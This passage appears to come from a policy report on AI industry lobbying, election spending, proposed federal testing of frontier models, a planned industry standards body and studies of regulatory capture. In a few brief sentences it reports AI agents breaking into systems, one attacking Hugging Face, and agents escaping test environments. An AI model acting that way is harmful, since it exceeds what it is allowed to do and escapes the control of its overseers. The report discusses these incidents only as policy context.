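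The shrinking gap helps his argument less than it seems to. If a lead lasts only months, a country has less to gain from sacrificing safety for it, but a short delay can also erase it. His second point matters more for the state laws, because they delay developers so little. None of the three laws requires a developer to stop training or wait for official approval. OpenAI's own pauses in August and September 2026 took 25 days, longer than any delay these laws require. The China argument would deserve more weight against a licensing system that took six months to approve each model.

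The claim that Chinese companies escape state law also depends on how legislators write the threshold. New York's original bill would have covered more of them because its threshold counted computing costs rather than revenue, though the state might not have been able to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, suggests addressing the problem directly by letting American laboratories work with Chinese ones on common tests and ways to verify them.

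### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Infobae reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, each company's highest quarterly total so far. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives the totals for the first half of the year.

| | January–June 2026 | Average per quarter in that half | July–September 2026 | Nine months |
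|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $1.77 million | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.11 million | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI both used the definition of lobbying in the federal disclosure law, so their figures are comparable. Nvidia reported $2.15 million for the third quarter using the tax code's definition, which also covers lobbying of state governments and campaigns aimed at the public. The three reported figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the accounting methods.

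These are small sums for companies that spend billions of dollars on compute. The filings list subjects but not the companies' positions on them. Anthropic's included online child safety, chip exports and data centres' electricity costs. OpenAI's covered safety oversight, tests of its models' hacking abilities, and protection from competition law when rival developers share information. Such protection could matter for joint safety commitments, but it is unclear from the filing whether OpenAI wanted to share warnings about dangerous models or other information.

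The company that had supported the most state safety bills also reported spending more on lobbying than OpenAI. Using lobbying expenditure to measure resistance to regulation would therefore wrongly suggest that this company was more resistant than OpenAI.

### The elections of 2026

Election spending was many times larger. It included spending by two opposing networks of super PACs, Leading the Future, which wanted light federal regulation of AI, and Public First, which wanted stricter rules. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided at the time. Public First spent over $63 million by its own figures, and 10 of its 17 candidates won.

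Public First and Leading the Future had different kinds of donor, though reports often describe the two sides simply as Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV Profit describes Public First as funded by Amodei and other safety advocates. Scripps News reviewed federal election records and found that half of the $80 million Public First's fund had raised came from Anthropic. Leading the Future's $125 million came from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

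| Donor | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | About $40 million | The company's |
| Greg Brockman, to Leading the Future in 2026 | $25 million | His own |
| Greg and Anna Brockman, all campaigns | $50 million | Their own |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, all campaigns | $116 million | Theirs, as the press reported it |
| Elon Musk, all campaigns | More than $445 million | His own |

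The rows overlap because the totals for all campaigns can include gifts to the AI groups. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) is the source for the Brockmans' and the two investors' totals, and reports that most of this money went to Republicans. Musk spent much more than either AI network, but he has many political interests besides AI, and nobody can tell how much of his spending concerned xAI. Meta also announced its own super PACs in 2025, funded with company money.

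Anthropic made its gift as a company, acting on its interests, its principles or both, whereas Brockman's gifts show what OpenAI's president wanted. OpenAI supported New York's rewritten RAISE Act in December 2025, and within months Brockman's money was helping to defeat one of the law's sponsors.

That sponsor, Alex Bores, lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026. A committee linked to Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

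The defeat may have frightened other legislators who were considering AI bills. It also hurt the winning group's funding. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Staff pressure on company safety policies is hard to document, but here it appears to have stopped a specific payment.

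Leading the Future's win rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%. These figures are very weak evidence of which group had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance can expect 42 of the 48 to win even if its money has no effect. A group that backs only candidates in close races will win about half of them, but may still have changed several results.

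Researchers would need to compare each candidate with similar ones who got no help to estimate the money's effect, which is difficult because the donors chose whom to help. Democrats also did very well nationally in November, and many had campaigned against data centres and technology companies, so some of Public First's candidates might have won without its support. On the other side, Leading the Future's network spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. By the election, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

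Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

Donors could still have influence that election results don't show. A donor may get a meeting, and a legislator may quietly drop an amendment. This kind of influence helps opponents of regulation more than supporters, because a bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and opponents need to stop it at only one of those steps. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point when he told reporters that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Public First could therefore have changed more election results than Leading the Future and still see no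 law pass.

### Can an industry capture regulation when it is divided?

Under Stigler's theory, a small, wealthy industry should organise well and get the regulation it wants. The frontier developers are few and wealthy, but they don't want the same regulation. They split over SB 1047, preemption and the Illinois audit, and in Bores's race money from one developer and money from another's president went to opposing sides. Any claim that policy moved towards "the industry" would therefore have to specify which part of it.

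The two sides may not cancel each other out. NDTV Profit observes that both networks promote AI and are funded largely by technology money. In 2026 they disagreed mostly about preemption and about duties such as transparency and audits. Liccardo has said that disclosure, transparency and outside audits could move quickly in Congress because both the large developers and the safety advocates support them. Bills that developers and their critics both support have a clear advantage over bills that every developer might oppose, such as a strict liability law. A divided industry could therefore limit which rules legislators seriously consider, without anyone having planned it.

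The history of the state bills offers some evidence for the more specific charge of regulatory capture. The letters against SB 1047 were certainly deliberate, as Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. California dropped most of that bill's liability and testing duties, and New York dropped the audit and the ban on unsafe releases from its own bill. It is harder to say whether the public lost. Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough in 2024 to write good testing rules, and its own experts have since had trouble with such tests, which supports that argument.

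SB 315 doesn't refute the theory of capture either, since the developers weren't united against it. The trade groups opposed the bill and lost, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The audit may suit Anthropic, which already pays outsiders to check its procedures and would like its competitors to do the same. But if Anthropic wanted only this advantage, it could have endorsed the bill without also giving about $40 million to a campaign for stricter rules, some of which would bind Anthropic too.

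## The 2026 proposals for testing frontier models

None of the three state safety laws lets an official keep a model off the market, but in June 2026 the federal government did so using export controls, which are rules about the technology that companies may send abroad. Its order froze Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, overnight. Anthropic negotiated for about two and a half weeks to get them back, with no established procedure to follow, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in early July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

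Officials mainly feared hacking. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Such a model can help software owners fix the flaws or help attackers exploit them.

Before these interventions, a company that opposed a testing law could hope to release its models without any test if Congress did nothing. Afterward, it also had to consider that officials might freeze a model without warning, for reasons it couldn't predict. A testing law with fixed deadlines and a right of appeal looks much better than that risk, even to a company that doesn't think its models are dangerous.

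### An unpublished rulebook

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). A clause quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* rules out any new "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Yet within a month the administration had used a different power to much the same effect as licensing.

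The companies had some influence on the order. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that the White House rejected in May allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. They got most of the reduction they asked for, though the scheme was voluntary.

The order gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified measure of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the central role of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, whose director decides which models count as "covered".

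On 4 August officials presented the resulting review process at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. The administration doesn't plan to publish it, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main points from people familiar with it. The process covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though one of her sources said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies then review it in a secure environment, where they log all access in detail. The developer's own employees may also have only limited access to the model during the review. That would extend the review to internal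 use, which regulators otherwise struggle to see.

Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which wants lighter rules, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency in charge instead of the security services.

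Smaller and open-source developers also complained that only a handful of companies had taken part in the discussions. The process apparently leaves out open-weight models, and some of these developers feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's implied approval. Others pointed out that companies trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles. The exclusion is odd on security grounds, since the models that most worry the US government include open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

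The secrecy also makes it hard to apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because outsiders cannot compare this policy with an earlier draft or even read the final version.

The new process added to older arrangements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to their models before and after release. Anthropic says it also submits models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by former senior AI officials at the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes such arrangements as limited because a company grants access at its own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

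### Three designs for a tester

Leaders of the three companies that had done most to shape the state laws or the safety frameworks also published plans for more permanent oversight that summer. In OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June, Khan proposed a stronger CAISI that would have to test the most capable models but couldn't stop their release. Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework the same month, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the regulator he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a body that would begin with voluntary tests and be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

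| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, plus private assessors that CAISI certifies | The developer, then at least one independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later | A new standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Who can block a release | Nobody; CAISI recommends changes | A federal agency, for listed violations and perhaps only through the courts | Nobody at first; later a model must pass before it can enter the US market |
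| Who pays | Congress funds CAISI; developers hire their own auditors | Left open: developers, a pooled industry fund or the government | Mostly the industry |
| Who is covered | The most capable models | Developers of models trained with over 10^25 operations, if they have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Any model that reaches set benchmark scores, open or closed, from any country |
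| What happens to state law | Federal law replaces it on frontier safety | It stays unless Congress passes something at least as strong as Anthropic's plan | Not addressed |

All three companies wanted outsiders to test frontier models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* presented these plans, along with a separate one from Sam Altman, as a remarkable convergence. But OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, still disagree on state law about as much as they did on federal preemption in 2025.

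The designs would treat the same case very differently. Suppose a developer wants to release a model, and a competent outsider finds that the model would help amateurs make a biological weapon even with its safeguards on.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would report this and recommend fixes. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model. It might face lawsuits if something went wrong, since the blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability. Under Anthropic's plan, the evaluator's finding would count as a violation, so the agency could seek a fine or a ban. Under Hassabis's plan, the company could release the model during the voluntary period but not once the test became compulsory.

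Anthropic lists several safeguards against overreach that legislators could choose from. One of them would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could still reject an evaluator that was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or hadn't been given enough time. But if the evaluator, a private organisation engaged by the developer, had none of these problems and found the risk acceptable, the agency would have to accept its view even if agency staff disagreed.

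The regulator Anthropic proposed is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. The framework calls for a way to "block or deter" dangerous models, and a large fine would count as deterring. Blocking is one of several "possible approaches", and legislators could start with something lighter. Axios, however, described the regulator as an agency that could block a release from its first day.

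### What each company stood to gain

OpenAI releases new versions often and argues that it learns from how people use them. In its blueprint, it asks for a legal deadline for each CAISI test. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release its model without penalty. This would protect OpenAI's release schedule, but it would also let Congress disable the testing system without repealing the law, by underfunding CAISI.

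OpenAI says the new institution shouldn't have the power to block releases because it needs time to become competent and because no single gatekeeper should control the field. However, the blueprint doesn't describe this limit as temporary. It calls for governments, not "private companies acting alone", to decide the rules, but lets the company decide whether to release a model.

Other parts of the blueprint are hard to explain as an attempt to weaken oversight. OpenAI wants CAISI to become a permanent agency with competitive pay, access to classified computers and a director who reports to a cabinet member. It also wants regular outside checks on models that companies use internally, and on how close AI is to improving itself without human help. A company that benefited from an ignorant regulator would not ask for these measures unless it was sure Congress would reject them.

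The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems. The ban is sensible for a government that handles secrets, but it would also favour companies that CAISI already tests, including OpenAI, over foreign and open-weight competitors.

In its plan, Anthropic asks developers for a safety framework, a report with each major release and a risk report at least every six months, all of which it already publishes. A competitor with fewer such reports would have more new work. Anthropic also asks for California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which is less strict than the law in New York and Illinois.

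But raising rivals' costs doesn't explain the power to block, which would apply first to the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. The fines Anthropic proposed would also rise with worldwide revenue. Anthropic may have wanted protection from arbitrary decisions more than freedom from regulation. The framework would forbid the agency to favour or punish a developer for anything unrelated to its test results, and would give developers a quick appeal to a court. Anthropic had neither protection when the government froze its models.

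In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a different reason for asking for more than he did in 2024. He argues, as Anthropic did in its letters on SB 1047, that detailed rules would have been premature then. By 2026, he writes, the cyber risk was plain, and he expected biological risks to follow. He wants lighter regulation in other fields, such as drug approval, where he worries more that slow officials will hold back useful discoveries made with AI. That view also suits a company that sells AI to researchers, though many people with no commercial interest in AI share it.

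Hassabis argued that companies were in a commercial and geopolitical race and that the technology was advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He told Axios that within 18 months the dangerous capabilities could be in open-source models that no government controls, although he also expected risks from the large companies' own future models. Google can easily afford to help fund a testing body. It also earns most of its money from advertising, so delaying a new model would presumably hurt it less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic.

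Hassabis's plan would cover free models that compete with Google's paid ones, including Chinese models. He suggested that being classed as a "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige, which would help with marketing. But Google's own models would certainly need to pass the tests too. Axios describes the document as a personal manifesto, and Hassabis left his job as chief executive within about three weeks of publishing it, according to Nolan. Google nevertheless joined the effort to build the body he described.

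Altman separately proposed an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Countries that met its standards would get access to frontier models and markets. The main difficulty, SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, is that outsiders can see very little of a model being trained inside a company's data centre, whereas inspectors can walk around an aircraft or a uranium plant.

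### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a few weeks in the summer, Hassabis's idea looked likely to become federal policy. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials drafted an executive order for a public-private body.

The order stalled. The Information, a technology news site, attributed the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to 李's summary in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find a consensus within the industry before the government got involved. Because the industry was divided, this condition allowed its least willing members to block government involvement.

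Anthropic, OpenAI and Google went ahead with a standards body on their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had been discussing it before Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the project on 15 September. By 24 September the companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and planned to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would operate without government oversight and that nobody had set out what enforcement powers it would have.

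The authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and decide what qualifications auditors need. It would also define how the companies' voluntary commitments should work, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Those commitments were vague, which was one of the main problems Wang and colleagues had when they tried to score them.

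The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought it should, because CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. They may be right about CAISI, but if a private authority tests models well, Congress has less reason to pay for a public tester. The companies would then be tested by a body that they fund and can leave.

The names under consideration show how few people have the right expertise. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, already advised CAISI and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The list also included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as a possible chair and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, as a possible chief executive. 李 adds that the group hadn't yet approached some of the people on the list.

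The industry already had an organisation for common safety standards, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum lets its members share research and information about threats, but it can't discipline them. The new authority was supposed to be more forceful and to take a direct part in evaluation. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that the new authority would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating an institution.

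In early December there was still no public sign of a launch. The signatories of September's White House accord are coordinating their work through the Forum, so two industry groups may write standards for the same auditors.

This history only partly fits forestalling theory. Companies that set up a private body to avoid regulation wouldn't normally start by asking the government to supervise it. These three did, and some of their representatives still hoped for a formal relationship later. Zuckerberg and Huang had more success in keeping the government out, by objecting in public and without promising anything at that stage. But once the authority exists, its founders could point to it when a legislator proposes something stricter.

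### Slowing down without breaking the law

Amodei's statement of 12 September also called for slower development. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported the idea, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Huang called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and unscientific. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and asked for national and international standards.

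Even if four of the five frontier developers want to go more slowly, they may not agree to do so, partly because such an agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A promise by rival companies to hold back their next models for six months looks a lot like a limit on output. Offenders can go to prison, and anyone who suffered financially can sue for three times the loss.

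Such promises are legally suspect because they can be very profitable. Suppose five developers each plan to spend $5 billion on a new model and cut the price of the old one when the new one arrives. If they all wait six months, each postpones the spending and keeps charging the old price, while customers pay more and wait longer for the new model. The effect is the same whether the companies were worried about safety or only said they were, and a judge would have trouble telling which.

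Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement between competitors. In the 1970s an American engineers' association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments belong in Congress.

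Joint standards are safer legally, because courts weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. A common test for cyberattack skills makes models easier to compare and puts little burden on rivals. But companies can also use a standard to exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many states adopted as law. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and won by four votes. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the antitrust laws applied to them. A frontier standard that open-weight models could never meet might attract a similar lawsuit.

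OpenAI's blueprint therefore asks for "legal certainty" when developers work together on safety. Khan lists the sharing of threat intelligence, testing methods, best practices and lessons from incidents. An agreed slowdown isn't on the list and would need much broader protection. Congress could reasonably protect information sharing without protecting a slowdown, since a warning that a rival's agents have found a way out of a test environment doesn't harm customers.

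A company can legally slow down on its own, as OpenAI did in August and September. Companies that want to slow down together can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. Congress can also pass an antitrust exemption or order the slowdown itself.

The remaining possibility is supervision by a public agency. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix their commissions jointly because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had the power to review the rates and used it. A broker had won an earlier case against the exchange, which had cut the broker off without a hearing or outside supervision.

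Hassabis wrote that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. It might have been able to do this under federal supervision. The version that the three companies are now building has no supervisor, so it would have much less legal protection if it tried to coordinate a slowdown, which is when Hassabis thought it would matter most.

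### Why brokers and nuclear plants obey

FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses individuals and settles disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that it is a private non-profit funded by its members. Its power comes from the government. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to belong, so expulsion ends its business. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its decisions and can step in if FINRA fails to enforce the law.

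FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, and few of them could threaten it by leaving. If three AI companies funded a standards body equally, any of them could cut its budget by a third by leaving. Such a body is easier to set up when the industry has only a few large companies, but it would also have more trouble disciplining them.

The nuclear industry is closer to AI in size. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, and most of them don't want their peers to see that they have the worst plant.

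In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why this works. After Three Mile Island, every company believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to help pay an accident's victims once the damaged plant's own insurance runs out. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

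Even so, INPO needed help from the public regulator. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

| What gives the rules force | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
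|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator behind it | The SEC | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None |
| Cost of a bad result | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums, attention from the regulator | Not decided |
| Link between members' fates | Weak | Strong: shared accident costs and public fear | Partial |
| Do members compete for customers? | Yes | Hardly, when INPO was founded | Yes, intensely |

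An incident at one AI company does affect the others to some extent. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face led to questions about every developer's agents, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins by their own models. But no law like the nuclear one makes AI developers pay for each other's accidents, and an insurer would struggle to price an AI catastrophe because none has happened.

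Competition may be the bigger difference. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could tell the staff of a plant in Georgia everything he knew without his company losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same businesses, and an inspector from one would learn valuable secrets at the other.

AI testing also creates problems that did not arise under either model. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that a FINRA inspection has never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body that tested every frontier model before release would hold detailed knowledge of how to misuse all of them, and foreign spies would want it. Like the developers, it would also lack settled tests. A certificate also provides little information about a system that changes after the inspection.

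The article says a FINRA-style body could still work if the SEC or a similar agency supervised it. It compares industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings, a practice that badly damaged trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. Under its proposal, AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define what counts as safe. To address the same problem, Anthropic's framework suggests that a government agency grade the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that no developer can choose a lenient one. The three companies' plan, as reported in September, didn't explain how the authority would handle either problem.

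### The objection from smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote that nobody disputed the need for guardrails, but he did dispute "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as The Straits Times quotes him. Axios also pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated and costly certification, while start-ups don't.

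Supporters of the plans reply that small firms are exempt, which answers most of the argument about cost. A developer with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million would have no obligations under Anthropic's plan, even if it trained a very large model. The plan would apply to young companies with little revenue only if they spent over $1 billion a year on research. Hassabis's plan would exempt every model below the frontier, whoever makes it.

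His exemption, however, depends on what a model can do, not on the size of the company. A small developer that trained an unusually capable model would have to pass the same test as Google. Passing could be much harder for an open-weight developer. If testers find a problem after release, Google can change the model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A careful tester would therefore have to demand more from the open model before release. That would favour closed developers even if none of them had any role in the test.

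Leaving open models out altogether, as the August process apparently does, has the opposite effect. If closed models waited 30 days for a review and open ones didn't, open developers would close about a month of their six- or seven-month lag in cyber skills. A capability that officials had examined in a closed model could also appear half a year later in an open one without any review. An exemption for open models is therefore hard to defend for long on safety grounds, whatever its effect on competition.

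Exempting small developers from testing also doesn't give them a part in writing the tests. Hassabis's proposed board would have a majority of independent members and seats for open-source representatives. The three companies' plan was less definite on this point in September. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers weren't expected to be included in the first round of evaluations but could be included later, under thresholds that the authority would set. They might then have to meet standards that their competitors had already written.

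Gomez's later conduct suggests he meant what he said about guardrails. In November Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that commits companies to allow some independent testing, follow common technical standards and shut systems down in an emergency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were among the ten companies that signed, along with the governments of France, Canada and four other countries, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed.

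## What studies across many cases show about capture and concentration

Each case so far concerns one pledge, policy or law. Several researchers have looked for patterns across many cases. Their work is most useful for understanding how AI companies try to influence policy. It provides much less evidence about how often the companies succeed, and none of it measures whether the public ended up worse off.

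### Interviews and news reports

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic account of capture in American AI policy. It defines capture much as Carpenter and Moss do, so lobbying that fails or does no harm doesn't count.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. They didn't contact anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways to influence policy and picked those they thought mattered most for AI.

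| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Claiming that regulation would lose a race with China; offering company safety policies as the starting point for law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research, or working with researchers who lack computing power |
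| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data; publicising favourable uses of AI |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to engineers and well-known executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they saw. They mainly feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is what people usually mean by capture in public debate.

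Interviews like these are good evidence that a practice exists. If people from different organisations describe the same private dinners and the same arguments about China, both are probably real. But the counts don't measure how well each channel works. Interviewees can only report what they have noticed, a printed list may prompt them, and Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through personal contacts. The findings are also dated. Only four experts called donations important, but that was two years before large sums of AI money went into the 2026 elections.

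The interviewees also disagreed about what AI regulation is for. They named 14 different goals, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in more than seven interviews. People who disagree about the goal of regulation will also disagree about whether a policy undermined it.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 patterns of corporate capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and counted examples of them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a private forum where the researchers had been sharing news about the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the EU's negotiations on the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

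The researchers found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and what the researchers call "elusion of law", which covers breaking laws or reading them in a self-serving way. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 articles and misinterpreted them in 14. About half the articles included an argument for the companies' position, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

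The frequencies depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum but 3% of those from Reuters. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry jobs, appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. News agencies report lawsuits and fines more readily than private meetings, which may be why lawbreaking appears so often and lobbying so rarely in the Reuters sample.

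The patterns were also hard to identify. Two researchers coded each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They then discussed every difference and dropped labels they couldn't agree on, so the final figures depend on those discussions and another team might get different ones.

A bigger problem is that most of the 27 patterns describe attempts at influence, so a company that lobbies and loses can still add to the count. Strict bills usually attract more lobbying than mild ones, so a high count could even mean that legislators are doing something companies dislike. Some patterns needn't involve influencing regulators. If the authorities fine a company for breaking a privacy law, the law is working, yet an article about the case could still add to the count.

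Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show any effect on regulation, and one of the researchers repeats the point in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency, which may be right, but the 249 instances don't establish it.

The interviews and the news reports both indicate that companies put much of their effort into shaping how people talk about regulation. Because the methods are so different, the similar results lend the finding some support, but they are not fully independent, since Birhane's team knew the earlier study when they drew up their list.

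### Evidence in public comments

American agencies must usually publish draft rules, invite comments from anyone, and consider the comments they receive. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described how well-resourced companies could exploit this process through "information capture", submitting so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else. If AI companies do this, their comments should contain an unusual amount of evidence.

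In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this on 2,664 comments about 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. On a test set, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations that human readers had marked.

Comments from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses cited mostly websites. Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses did, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

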